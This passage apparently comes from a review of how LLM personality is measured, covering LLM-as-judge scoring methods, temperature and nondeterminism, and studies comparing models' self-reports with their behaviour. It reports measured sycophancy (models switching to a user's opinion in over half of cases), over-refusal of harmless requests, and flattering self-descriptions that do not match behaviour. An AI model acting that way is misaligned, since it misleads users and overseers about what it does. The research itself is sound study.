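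|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 3 | 3.85 |
| Second answer | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 4 | 3.84 |

The judge barely distinguishes between the two answers, but the greedy score rises by a full point from the first to the second, while the mean score falls by 0.01. The greedy score is also a poor summary of the judge's scoring of the first answer, because the judge gives a probability of 0.60 to scores above 3.

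Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two methods on a different task, picking the better of two replies to a user. Their judges were GPT-4o and three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the pointwise version, the judge gave each reply its own score from 1 to 9, and the reply with the higher score counted as the judge's pick. A correct pick earned 1, a tie 0.5 and a wrong pick 0.

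The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases. The cases combine four judges, three ways of asking for a judgment, prompts with and without written reasoning, and five sets of replies. They overlap too much to count as 120 independent tests, but the advantage was large in pointwise scoring. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy on the RewardBench collection rose from 84.0% with the mode to 88.0% with the mean, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

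Ties account for nearly all of the 4.0-percentage-point gain from using the mean. GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and on those pairs the mean picked the better reply 72% of the time. Since a tie already counts as half a correct choice, the gain from ties is 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 3.7 percentage points. Where the most probable scores differed, the two methods were about equally accurate. The mean is therefore useful mainly when the difference between two replies is too small to show up in whole-number scores.

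This probably applies to single personality items, where a judge with a five-point scale will often give two chatbots the same score. Trait scores tie less often because they average eight or more items, so the gain may be smaller. The probability-weighted mean also doesn't correct a judge that is too lenient, because leniency shifts all the probabilities.

A finer scale doesn't prevent ties if the judge still returns its most probable score. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 9-point scale with a 99-point one, ties between GPT-4o's most probable scores rose from 17% to 20%, while ties between its rounded means fell from 16% to 3%. One reason the most probable scores still tied is that judges give round numbers higher probabilities. In one test, GPT-4o gave a typical multiple of 5 a probability of 0.036 and the numbers next to it only 0.002. Ringwald and colleagues' judges, which rated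 diaries from 0 to 100 at temperature 0, may also have favored round numbers, although averaging over 15 diaries and six models would have removed much of the effect.

Researchers who can't see the probabilities can estimate the mean by sampling the judge repeatedly at a temperature of 1, but this takes many calls. For the first answer in the table, a single rating has a standard deviation of 0.79, so reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 63 calls.

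### Written reasoning before the score

Many judging prompts ask for an explanation before the score. Wang and colleagues found that asking for one makes the judge's probabilities more concentrated. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's pointwise scores on RewardBench fell from 0.103 without an explanation to 0.039 with one. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.101 to 0.060.

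The judge may be no more certain overall. Suppose a judge writes a favourable explanation 60% of the time and then gives a 5, and otherwise writes an unfavourable one and gives a 3. Its average score over many explanations is 4.2. But once it has written the favourable explanation, it gives the 5 a probability close to 1, so the probability-weighted mean score is also close to 5. The probabilities of the final score don't show the judge's uncertainty about which explanation to write.

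Explanations lowered judges' accuracy more when the researchers used the mean than when they used the mode. For pointwise scoring on RewardBench, leaving explanations out raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points with the mean and 1.4 points with the mode. Across the two formats that asked for scores, judges did better without explanations in 30 of 40 cases with the mean.

Most of the loss in accuracy comes from the smaller judges. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's pointwise accuracy using the mean was 87.4% with an explanation and 88.0% without one. On MT-Bench, it was 83.6% with an explanation and 83.2% without. When judges chose the better reply without scoring either, explanations helped the smaller models, in one case raising accuracy from 33.4% to 75.4%.

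These results don't show that personality judges should stop explaining their ratings. Wang and colleagues tried only one explanation prompt per format, with models from 2024, and generated each explanation greedily. They did not test averaging over several sampled explanations, which would restore some of the lost spread. Apart from any effect on accuracy, explanations also let a researcher check whether the judge misunderstood a reverse-keyed item.

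### What a higher temperature does to a judge

If the judge returns a single sampled score, a higher temperature adds noise. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured this noise in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*. They had a model write replies at several intended levels of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A judge then scored such replies from −10 to +10.

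To check the judge's stability, they took 30 replies, ten each from the lowest, neutral and highest levels, and had the judge score each reply five times at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. The standard deviation of the five scores averaged 0.07, 0.59 and 1.01, respectively. A standard deviation of 1.01 would be about 0.2 points on the BFI's 1-to-5 scale. At temperature 0.5, at least half of the replies got the same score all five times, so the variation came from the rest.

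The ranking of the replies barely changed across temperatures. The rank correlation between the average score and the intended level was 0.88 at temperature 0, 0.89 at 0.5 and 0.88 at 1.

Ranking was easy in this test because the three levels were far apart. In the full set of replies, the average scores were −9.2 at the lowest level, 6.0 at the neutral level and 9.5 at the highest. Noise of one point rarely reverses the 15-point gap between the lowest and neutral levels, and averaging five scores reduces the noise. Two chatbots with similar levels of agreeableness would be much easier to confuse. The 0.88 also measures agreement with the level the researchers asked the model to write at, not with human ratings.

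### Repeatable ratings that disagree with people

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) found a wide gap between repeatability and accuracy in two small judges, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each judge rated the quality of 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people rated the same answers.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
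| Correlation with the average human rating | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human rating | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average lean above the human rating | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The more repeatable judge was further from the human ratings. The human raters' scores correlated at 0.967 on average, so disagreement among them can't explain this. The two judges also agreed more with each other (0.531) than either did with the human raters, which fits the earlier evidence that judges share mistakes.

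The test was unusual in using answers from a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters, and larger judges might do better. The correlations also varied by subject. Llama-3-8B's was 0.592 on factual questions but only 0.026 on mathematics, where it may not have been able to identify the right answer. Rating personality doesn't require identifying a right answer, so the exact figures don't apply to it.

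### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same output

At temperature 0, the scores that Bohacek and colleagues collected had a small spread of 0.07, though in theory it should have been zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces such variation to the servers that run the models.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model does a vast number of such additions for every token.

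The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the software may add in a different order for a small batch than for a large one. The same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at different times. This usually doesn't change a greedy answer, but if two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

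Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". When the company used software that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

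The problem is smaller for a questionnaire answered with digits, because each answer is a single token and can change only if two digits are nearly equally likely. A list of 44 written sentences has several hundred tokens, and a change in any of them could alter the rest of the text. A judge that writes an explanation before its score has the same problem.

### Models that reject the setting

Researchers can no longer choose greedy decoding with some recent models. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request sets a non-default temperature. OpenAI's API reference page, *Create chat completion*, also warns that the available settings differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models.

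According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, a temperature sent to that model through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, has no effect. A researcher could set the temperature to 0, receive normal answers without an error to reveal the problem, and report a setting that never applied.

Spörer (2026) encountered these limits while testing 20 models on company reports for *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* Kimi K2.6 did not accept a temperature of 0, so he omitted the setting for that model. He used the providers' default temperatures for the subject models and lists this as a limit on reproducibility.

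The judge also changed during the study. Claude Opus 4.6 graded 16 of the models at temperature 0, and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the other four. Opus 4.8 accepts only its default temperature, so those four models were probably graded at a different setting too. Spörer checked for such problems by having other judges regrade 100 answers, and they agreed on 89 to 94% of them. That is reassuring for right-or-wrong grades, but judges have more room to disagree on a five-point personality rating.

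### When to use it and what to report

Greedy decoding is a reasonable choice for the subject model when a study measures how answers vary with the prompt. Serapio-García and colleagues compared 1,250 combinations of persona and wording, and sampling would have added noise to each. Greedy decoding also suits tests of an application that runs at temperature 0. It is a poor choice for describing the personality users usually see in a chatbot, because they normally get sampled answers.

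Greedy decoding does little harm to a judge's scores when one score is clearly the most probable, or when the differences being compared are large and averaged over many items. If two chatbots are only 0.2 points apart, the mean score is safer. Researchers who can't obtain the probabilities can have the judge rate a subset of answers repeatedly at a higher temperature to find out how often two scores are about equally likely.

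Where sampling is possible, repeated calls to the judge can't replace new answers from the subject model. The earlier formula for wordings and runs also applies to answers and ratings. If a score has a standard deviation of 0.5 between answers and 0.3 between ratings of the same answer, averaging ten ratings of one answer gives a standard error of 0.51, while rating ten answers once each reduces it to 0.18 with the same number of judge calls. The study of 25 models, for instance, averages 30 runs.

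A reader who wants to interpret or repeat a measurement needs the following details, separately for the subject model and the judge:

- the exact model version, the service that provided access to it and the date
- the temperature and any other sampling settings, and whether the service applied them
- whether the model reasoned before answering or scoring
- whether the score is the most probable one, a mean of probabilities or an average of sampled scores
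- the number of runs, and whether each run used a new answer or only a new rating
- the standard deviation between runs, for each trait.

If a study used greedy decoding throughout, a standard deviation of zero between runs results from that setting and doesn't show that the score is precise. Variation across question orders or paraphrases is more informative, as are the probabilities of the competing answers, if the researcher can get them.

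## Do the scores predict what models do?

Precise settings and many repeats make a score more exact, but an exact score can still fail to predict what a model does in other tasks. The validation study of 18 models left it largely unclear whether scores make such predictions, because it mainly compared questionnaires with other questionnaires and with status updates that the models wrote from the same trait descriptions.

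Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-tuned models the BFI and a questionnaire about self-regulation, then tested their risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. They used research on people to set the expected direction of each link between a trait and a task. Only about 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the expected direction, compared with 50% by chance. Only Qwen3-235B clearly did better than chance, with 82% of its links in the expected direction.

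The design makes this result hard to interpret. The researchers analysed each model separately, across runs that differed only in temperature, random seed and a short system prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant". A model that is always agreeable and always gives in to users would show no correlation, because neither its score nor its behaviour would vary. This is a little like testing one person on 27 days to see whether they take more risks on the days when they rate themselves as slightly more extraverted.

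### Questions about one behaviour

Big Five questionnaires may also be the wrong tool for predicting behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, points out that even in people, correlations between broad traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed 0.20. At 0.20, the trait explains 4% of the variation in the behaviour. People's stated intentions to do a particular thing predict it much better, with a correlation of about 0.47, or 22% of the variation.

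The follow-up compares the two kinds of question in 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1, on four tasks:

- **Risk-taking:** In each of 20 rounds of a card game, the model chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over. Safe cards earn points, but one to three cards in the deck wipe out the round's gains and add a penalty.
- **Sycophancy:** The model answers 52 moral dilemmas with yes or no, then answers each one again after the user has stated the opposite opinion. The measure is how often it switches to the user's side.
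- **Honesty:** The model answers 30 factual questions, rates its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10, and rates it again when it sees the answer a second time.
- **Implicit bias:** The model assigns one of two groups to each word in a list, for example "Black" or "White" to "peace" and "violence".

The specific questions follow the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. It predicts a behaviour from a person's attitude to it, the social pressure they feel, their sense of control and their intention. For the card game, one item states an intention to stick to "a loss-averse strategy" in all 20 rounds, and the model rates its agreement from 1 to 7. The BFI items, such as "is talkative", don't mention a task.

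Each specific questionnaire has two versions, which name different strategies, such as using independent judgement or deferring to the user when uncertain. Running both versions with 27 combinations of temperature, seed and system prompt gives about 54 runs per model and task. The researchers correlated each model's ratings with how closely its behaviour matched the strategy in the questionnaire, then averaged the correlations across models.

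| Task | Specific questions, same conversation | Specific questions, separate conversations | Best Big Five trait, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.03 |

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as intentions do in people. The average correlation across honesty, sycophancy and the card game was 0.40. That average includes two kinds of question for each task, while the table shows only the stronger one. The Big Five predicted almost nothing. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a task in a single model, three were significant, fewer than the about four expected by chance.

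### How much the 0.40 and the 0.06 can bear

The 54 runs contain less information than their number suggests. For honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias, the results form two clusters, one for each version of the questionnaire. The correlation therefore mostly reflects one comparison per model, which is whether it behaves more in line with the strategy it rates higher. That also explains why the correlations for individual models are so extreme, ranging for honesty from −0.73 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.97 in Claude Haiku 4.5.

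Kocielnik and colleagues checked this by subtracting the results for one version from those for the other at each setting. If the link is more than a step between two clusters, settings with a larger change in the ratings should also have a larger change in behaviour. In the card game they did, with a correlation of 0.46. For sycophancy the correlation was −0.02. The card game has the weakest link in the table, but this check supports it best. (The check doesn't work for honesty, where the two strategies are not opposites.)

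A model's stated intention to be unbiased is poor evidence that it will be. The correlation for implicit bias was negative, which Kocielnik and colleagues had expected because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. A simpler explanation is that models endorse unbiased categorisation but give much the same stereotyped answers whichever strategy the questionnaire names. Their behaviour then matches the strategy they rate lower, which makes the correlation negative. In the comparison of matched settings, the link with the raw bias score was weakly positive (0.16).

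The data also can't rule out a link between Big Five scores and behavior in models about as weak as the one in people. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between agreeableness and sycophancy runs from −0.09 to 0.21, and the most favorable intervals for the other two tasks reach 0.18 and 0.19.

The Big Five scores also contained little that could predict behaviour. When the researchers repeated the questionnaire in a new conversation with the same temperature, seed and system prompt, the two sets of scores within a model correlated at only 0.01 to 0.10, depending on the trait. Nearly all the variation within a model was noise around its usual score, and that noise can't predict behaviour in another conversation.

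Eleven models are too few to settle whether a model with a higher score behaves differently from one with a lower score, which is what someone choosing between two chatbots needs to know. Models with higher average neuroticism took fewer risks in the card game, but this was the only one of eight such comparisons that was significant in the direction theory predicts. Another was significant in the opposite direction, with models that scored higher on openness showing more implicit bias. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that self-reports can help people choose a model, which seems optimistic on this evidence.

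### When the questionnaire is out of sight

A developer who gives a model a questionnaire before release wants to predict what it will do in later conversations that don't contain the questionnaire. In the second column of results above, the questionnaire and the task are in separate conversations. The link between scores and behavior disappears for sycophancy, becomes too weak to distinguish from zero for the card game, and mostly remains for honesty.

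The average for honesty obscures large differences between models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.3 70B have correlations of 0.86 to 0.97, while seven other models are at 0.15 or below. Across all tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation. Qwen3-235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14, although its correlation within one conversation was second only to that of Claude Haiku 4.5. It had also been the most promising model in the study by Han and colleagues.

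Kocielnik and colleagues explain the pattern with two mechanisms. In common-cause coupling, training has shaped both the model's answers about itself and its behaviour, so the two agree even if the answers are no longer in the model's context. In context priming, the questionnaire is still in context when the task begins and influences what the model does. For example, a model's earlier statement that it is "committed" to independent judgement works almost like an instruction, even though nobody told the model to be consistent.

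The raw results for sycophancy show how strong priming can be. The models switched to the user's opinion in 0% of cases after questions about independent judgement, 43% after questions about deferring, and 55% with no questionnaire in the conversation. A safety test that measured sycophancy after questions about independence in the same conversation would therefore have missed the problem, even though users talking to the model without a questionnaire would have seen it give in more than half the time.

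The pattern was weaker in the card game. Models turned over 8.1 cards per round after questions about a loss-averse strategy and 18.9 after questions about a gain-seeking one. In a separate conversation they turned over 8.9, so they seem to play cautiously by default.

The researchers also measured, in standard deviations, how far the change of strategy moved the ratings and the behaviour. Ratings moved by 0.9 and behaviour by 7.5 for sycophancy, compared with 3.0 and 0.7 for implicit bias. Ranking the tasks by the ratio of these two shifts gives the same order as ranking them by the strength of the link in separate conversations, ignoring its sign. This fits the idea that a link persists when the behaviour does not depend on the context, but with four tasks the two rankings would match by chance one time in 24.

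Even filling in the BFI, whose items don't mention moral dilemmas or card games, changed how models behaved in both. Afterwards, they switched to the user's opinion on the dilemmas in 17% of cases instead of 55%, and turned over 13.2 cards instead of 8.9. The study had no control condition in which models first answered unrelated questions, so the cause could be the personality items or just the longer conversation. Either way, researchers should measure behaviour in a separate conversation from the questionnaire.

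### Specific questions are not always enough

Broad questions do not seem to be the main problem. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned questionnaire statements into scenarios that call for the same disposition, and compared 25 models on four traits. Even with this close match, a model's self-report predicted its behaviour poorly and often failed to predict how it would rank against other models.

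Some of these mismatches are reasonable. A model may report that it tends to recommend considering the other person's perspective, then advise against doing so in a scenario where the other person's opinion is harmful. This is no more inconsistent than a trusting person refusing to give a stranger their bank password. But such exceptions don't easily explain why the ranking of models changes.

Questionnaires written specifically for language models can also fail to predict behaviour. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, the models' self-reports correlated at only 0.09 with human ratings of their behaviour.

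### Personas that change the answers but not the choices

Giving a model a persona creates more variation than changing its temperature, so it could reveal a link between scores and behavior that doesn't appear in the other runs. Kocielnik and colleagues repeated their tests with 30 short personas, such as "a former Olympic discus thrower" and "a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians". The models' self-reports became more stable, and the correlation between openness scores from separate conversations rose from 0.01 to 0.61.

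The link between scores and behaviour hardly improved. In separate conversations, the correlation rose from −0.07 to 0.09 for sycophancy but fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty, and no model that had lost the link regained it. However, the personas are a weak test because most of them, such as a discus thrower, have no obvious connection with tasks such as deciding how many cards to turn over.

Han and colleagues had used personas that described the trait itself. Telling models to be agreeable strongly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had no detectable effect on sycophancy. In the validation study, traits set by prompt did carry over into status updates, but a status update shows how a persona writes, whereas the dilemmas test whether the model changes a decision. An agreeable persona could easily make a model warmer in tone without making it more willing to change its answer.

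### Comparing answers with replies to everyday requests

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) used real requests, which are closer to what most people use chatbots for than card games and word lists. It compared the questionnaire profiles of eight open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families with the probabilities the models assign to ready-made replies.

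The replies come from Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 requests to chatbots and advice columns with five possible replies each. In earlier work, 681 people had filled in a ten-item Big Five questionnaire, the BFI-10, and rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking, with about 46 ratings per reply. A reply was tagged agreeable if its ratings had a correlation of at least 0.30 with people's agreeableness scores. The same rule gave 228 tags across the Big Five traits.

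To score a model, the researchers gave it a request and computed the probability that it would write each reply word for word. This is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens. A reply of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.01. Because the product becomes tiny for long replies, the researchers used its logarithm, which is −4.6 in this example. The score for a trait is then

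score = average over requests of (average log-probability of the replies tagged with that trait)

A less negative score means the model is more likely to write replies typical of people with that trait. The scores can't be compared between models, so the researchers ranked the five traits within each model and compared this ranking with the one from the questionnaire.

| Model | BFI-44 and BFI-10 | Replies and BFI-44 | Replies and BFI-10 |
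|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.70 | −0.50 | −0.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.89 | −0.50 | −0.67 |
| **Mean** | **0.77** | **0.26** | **0.11** |

On average, the two questionnaires agreed with each other much better than either did with the replies (p = 0.016). But some of that agreement was inevitable, because the BFI-10 is a short version of the BFI-44.

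Each number in the table ranks only five traits, which makes it very unstable. With five traits and no ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 20

Swapping two neighbouring traits lowers a perfect correlation to 0.90, and a random ranking typically gives a correlation about 0.5 away from zero. An average over eight independent models would still vary by about 0.18 by chance, so neither 0.26 nor 0.11 is clearly different from zero, and the true agreement could also be higher than either figure.

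Neuroticism has an especially large influence on the correlations. It ranks last for all eight models on the BFI-44, and for six of them it also ranks last in their replies. The two exceptions, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B, are the two models with a correlation of −0.50. If neuroticism ranked last in their replies too, with the other traits in the same order, their correlations would be 0.40 and 0.50, and the average for all eight models would rise from 0.26 to 0.50. Yet the neuroticism score is based on only five requests, compared with 53 for agreeableness.

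### Items that reveal what they measure

Song and colleagues attribute the gap to questionnaire items being easy to recognise. An item like "has a forgiving nature" plainly describes agreeableness, so a model can infer which trait is being measured and give the answer that fits its usual self-description, which may be flattering. There is no such clue when a user asks for advice about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema trip with a friend.

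To test this, the study gave seven of the models an item and a definition of a trait or value, and asked whether the item measured it. It scored the answers with F1, which is 1 if the model finds every correct match without false alarms and 0 if it finds none. The average was 0.83 for the BFI-44 and 0.09 for the requests with their replies. The low figure may be partly due to doubtful tags. With 46 raters, a correlation of 0.30 is barely significant, so among 2,600 combinations of reply and trait, roughly 55 would reach that value by chance even if no reply were related to any trait.

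Recognition shows that models could use the clues but not that they do. The researchers therefore rewrote all 44 BFI items to describe concrete behaviour without naming the trait:

| Original item | Disguised item |
|---|---|
| is talkative | keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say |
| can be somewhat careless | sometimes sends the email before noticing the attachment is missing |
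| worries a lot | lies awake replaying tomorrow's appointments and what could go wrong with each |

Answers to the disguised items were less consistent in all eight models. The trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the differences between item scores with the original wording but 24% with the disguised wording, compared with about 9% if the items were grouped at random. But average agreement with the replies rose from 0.26 to 0.46.

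This is good evidence that wording contributes to the consistency of models' answers, but the disguise changed other things too. A concrete situation involves more than one trait, and two concrete situations have less in common than two adjectives. People's answers might also be less consistent on the new items, but the study has no human comparison for them. Some of the situations fit a language model even worse than the original items do, since a model doesn't lie awake or send emails from a desk. Models also still recognised the disguised traits fairly often (the F1 score fell from 0.85 to 0.68). The rise in agreement with the replies is encouraging, but with five traits and eight models it could be due to chance.

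The study also offers some evidence on whether training makes models more agreeable or only makes them describe themselves that way. In four pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, tuning raised self-reported agreeableness every time, by 0.56 points on average. Across agreeableness and two similar values, benevolence and universalism, questionnaire scores rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, while reply-based scores rose in seven and fell in five. Tuning changed the models' preferences among the replies in similar ways across the four pairs, but these changes didn't match the changes in questionnaire scores.

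### What fixed replies can't show

The probability a model gives to a ready-made reply is closer to everyday behaviour than a self-rating is, because it depends on what the model would write to a user. But the measure is still indirect, since the model never writes the reply. To check whether the ready-made replies were plausible, Song and colleagues had each model write ten replies of its own to every request and ranked all 15 by probability. The most probable of the five ready-made replies had a median rank of 4, which suggests that at least one was usually plausible. For the two Gemma models, however, the median was 11, so all ten of the model's own replies were typically more probable than any of the ready-made ones. We may not learn much about the replies a model does write from its preference between two that it would hardly ever write.

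Length is another problem, because every extra token makes the log-probability more negative. In Qwen2.5 72B, agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion score −191.1, −189.3 and −192.3. If each token contributes about −1, an average difference of three tokens could reverse their order. Dividing each score by the number of tokens changed the average agreement with the BFI-44 from 0.26 to 0.17 and with the BFI-10 from 0.11 to 0.14, so length alone doesn't explain the gap between the methods.

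Dividing by length doesn't make the requests comparable, though. The agreeableness score comes from 53 requests and the openness score from 18, and some requests have more predictable replies than others. A trait can therefore rank high just because the replies to its requests are easier to predict. Comparing each tagged reply with the other replies to the same request would remove much of this problem.

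The human data also support the traits only weakly. The researchers assigned the tags using some of the raters and tested them on the rest. People did identify more with replies that matched their own questionnaire profile, but the correlation was only 0.034 after accounting for differences between replies and between people. The replies also failed to form clear groups by trait when the researchers used human ratings instead of model probabilities. The absence of such groups in the models' results is therefore weak evidence that models lack stable traits, since it could equally mean that these replies are poor at separating the Big Five.

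The method requires the probability of every token in a given reply, which many companies don't provide to outside researchers. It also covers only the first reply to a request. A model's agreeableness may show only after a user has objected several times, and to measure that, the model has to write its own replies and someone has to rate them.

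## Self-reports, human raters and judges compared across 25 models

In *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) had 500 people each complete a task with a different chatbot and then describe its personality. They compared these descriptions with the chatbots' own questionnaire answers.

All 500 chatbots ran on GPT-4o at temperature 0, with a prompt that gave each one a personality and a job. The prompt used adjectives from the validation study of 18 models to set one trait at an extreme, such as "extremely kind" for high agreeableness. The jobs were interviewing an applicant, helping with problems in public service, offering social support, planning a trip and teaching a topic. Afterwards, the user rated the chatbot on a 15-item Big Five questionnaire, and the chatbot rated itself on the same questionnaire and two longer ones.

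The chatbots' three self-reports agreed closely with one another, with an average correlation of about 0.85. They agreed much less with the users' ratings:

| Trait | Self-report and users, all tasks | Lowest task | Highest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Neuroticism | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.44 |
| Openness | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
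| Extraversion | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

Users easily noticed how agreeable a chatbot was. In the job interviews, they gave the agreeable chatbots an average of 4.20 for agreeableness and the disagreeable ones 1.57. For extraversion, the two groups got 3.70 and 3.40. In the teaching task, users' ratings of conscientiousness averaged 4.20 for chatbots set high on the trait and 4.17 for those set low, probably because any chatbot that completes the lesson seems conscientious.

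The design accounts for some of the disagreement. Only one user rated each chatbot, with three items per trait, so the ratings were noisy. Each prompt also set only one trait, so four out of five chatbots had no instruction about extraversion, for example, and probably differed less on it. Even so, the result is useful to weigh against the close match between questionnaires and status updates in the validation study, whose models didn't have to complete a task.

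The self-reports also correlated only weakly with a user-experience score, by no more than 0.17 in either direction. Users' ratings of the models' personalities correlated with it much more strongly, reaching 0.76 for conscientiousness in the travel task. That figure is probably too high, because the same person gave both ratings and a good conversation would have raised both.

### Questions written for chatbots

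Zou and colleagues tested one model under many personas, using questionnaires written for people. Juan Manuel Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested 25 models without personas, using questions written for language models. If the self-reports still failed to match behaviour, the cause could not be questions that only suit people, such as those about parties and belongings.

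Contreras started from 12 tendencies that researchers have documented in chatbots, including over-refusal (declining harmless requests), flattery, hedging and unrequested detail. Each tendency got 20 statements and five scenarios, for 300 items in total. The statements describe behaviour instead of feelings and avoid words such as "always", because models tend to give uniform answers to absolute claims. One over-refusal item is "I would rather over-refuse than under-refuse."

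The models came from 17 developers and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered every item 30 times at temperature 1.0, in a new conversation each time. Contreras had access to the answer probabilities for seven models. For these, the 30-run averages correlated at 0.999 with means calculated from the probabilities, so chance variation between runs is not a serious problem in these scores.

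A factor analysis sorted 100 of the 240 statements into five groups. The table also shows the question that raters later answered about the models' replies.

| Factor | Statements | Alpha | What raters judged about a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | 0.97 | Does it address the user's own situation? |
| Deference | 26 | 0.97 | Does it defer to the user instead of offering a judgement? |
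| Guardedness | 16 | 0.94 | Does it hold back from engaging with the request? |
| Boldness | 10 | 0.93 | Does it take an original approach? |
| Verbosity | 19 | 0.94 | Does it give more information than the user asked for? |

The factors reappeared almost unchanged when Contreras repeated the analysis on the other half of the runs, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because both halves came from the same 25 models. The choice of five factors was partly a judgement, since the rule planned in advance suggested 19, many of them small and hard to interpret. Contreras had set a minimum of 0.90 on a common index of how well such a structure fits the data, but the five factors reached 0.53 in a strict version of the test and 0.65 in a looser one.

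### What raters saw in the replies

To observe the models' behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 casual requests, four for each factor. One user asks how many litter boxes two cats need, another wants a name for the accounting department's kickball team, and a third plans to boil an expensive steak for an anniversary dinner. Every model answered each request five times, giving 2,500 replies. Three AI judges rated the replies, each skipping those from its own developer's models, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. Contreras then averaged the scores for each model, so every correlation below compares 25 pairs of averages.

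Human and judge ratings correlated at 0.51 on average across the five factors. Self-reports and human ratings correlated at only 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. People and judges thus found differences between the models that hardly showed up in the models' self-reports.

Noise in the human ratings could hide a real relation. The expected correlation between two noisy measures is at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For verbosity, the reliability was 0.99 for the self-reports between runs and 0.31 for the human averages, so the ceiling is √(0.99 × 0.31), or about 0.55. Dividing the observed correlation by this ceiling estimates the correlation without noise.

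| Factor | Reliability of human averages | Self-report and humans | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Deference | 0.31 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | 0.62 | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

Verbosity is the exception, perhaps because extra caveats and offers of help are visible in the text and do little to make a model look bad. Psychologists find something similar in people, whose self-ratings agree best with other people's ratings on traits that are easy to observe and not very flattering or embarrassing.

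The corrected correlation of 0.71 is fragile, though. The confidence interval of the uncorrected 0.40 includes zero, and leaving out one developer at a time gives values from 0.20 to 0.47. One model, GPT-5.4 Nano, has a great deal of influence because it rated its own verbosity 3.7 standard deviations below the average. Self-rated verbosity also correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote, compared with 0.44 for human ratings and 0.87 for judge ratings. The self-reports therefore mostly tracked something other than length, perhaps because many of the 19 statements concern disclaimers and closing offers.

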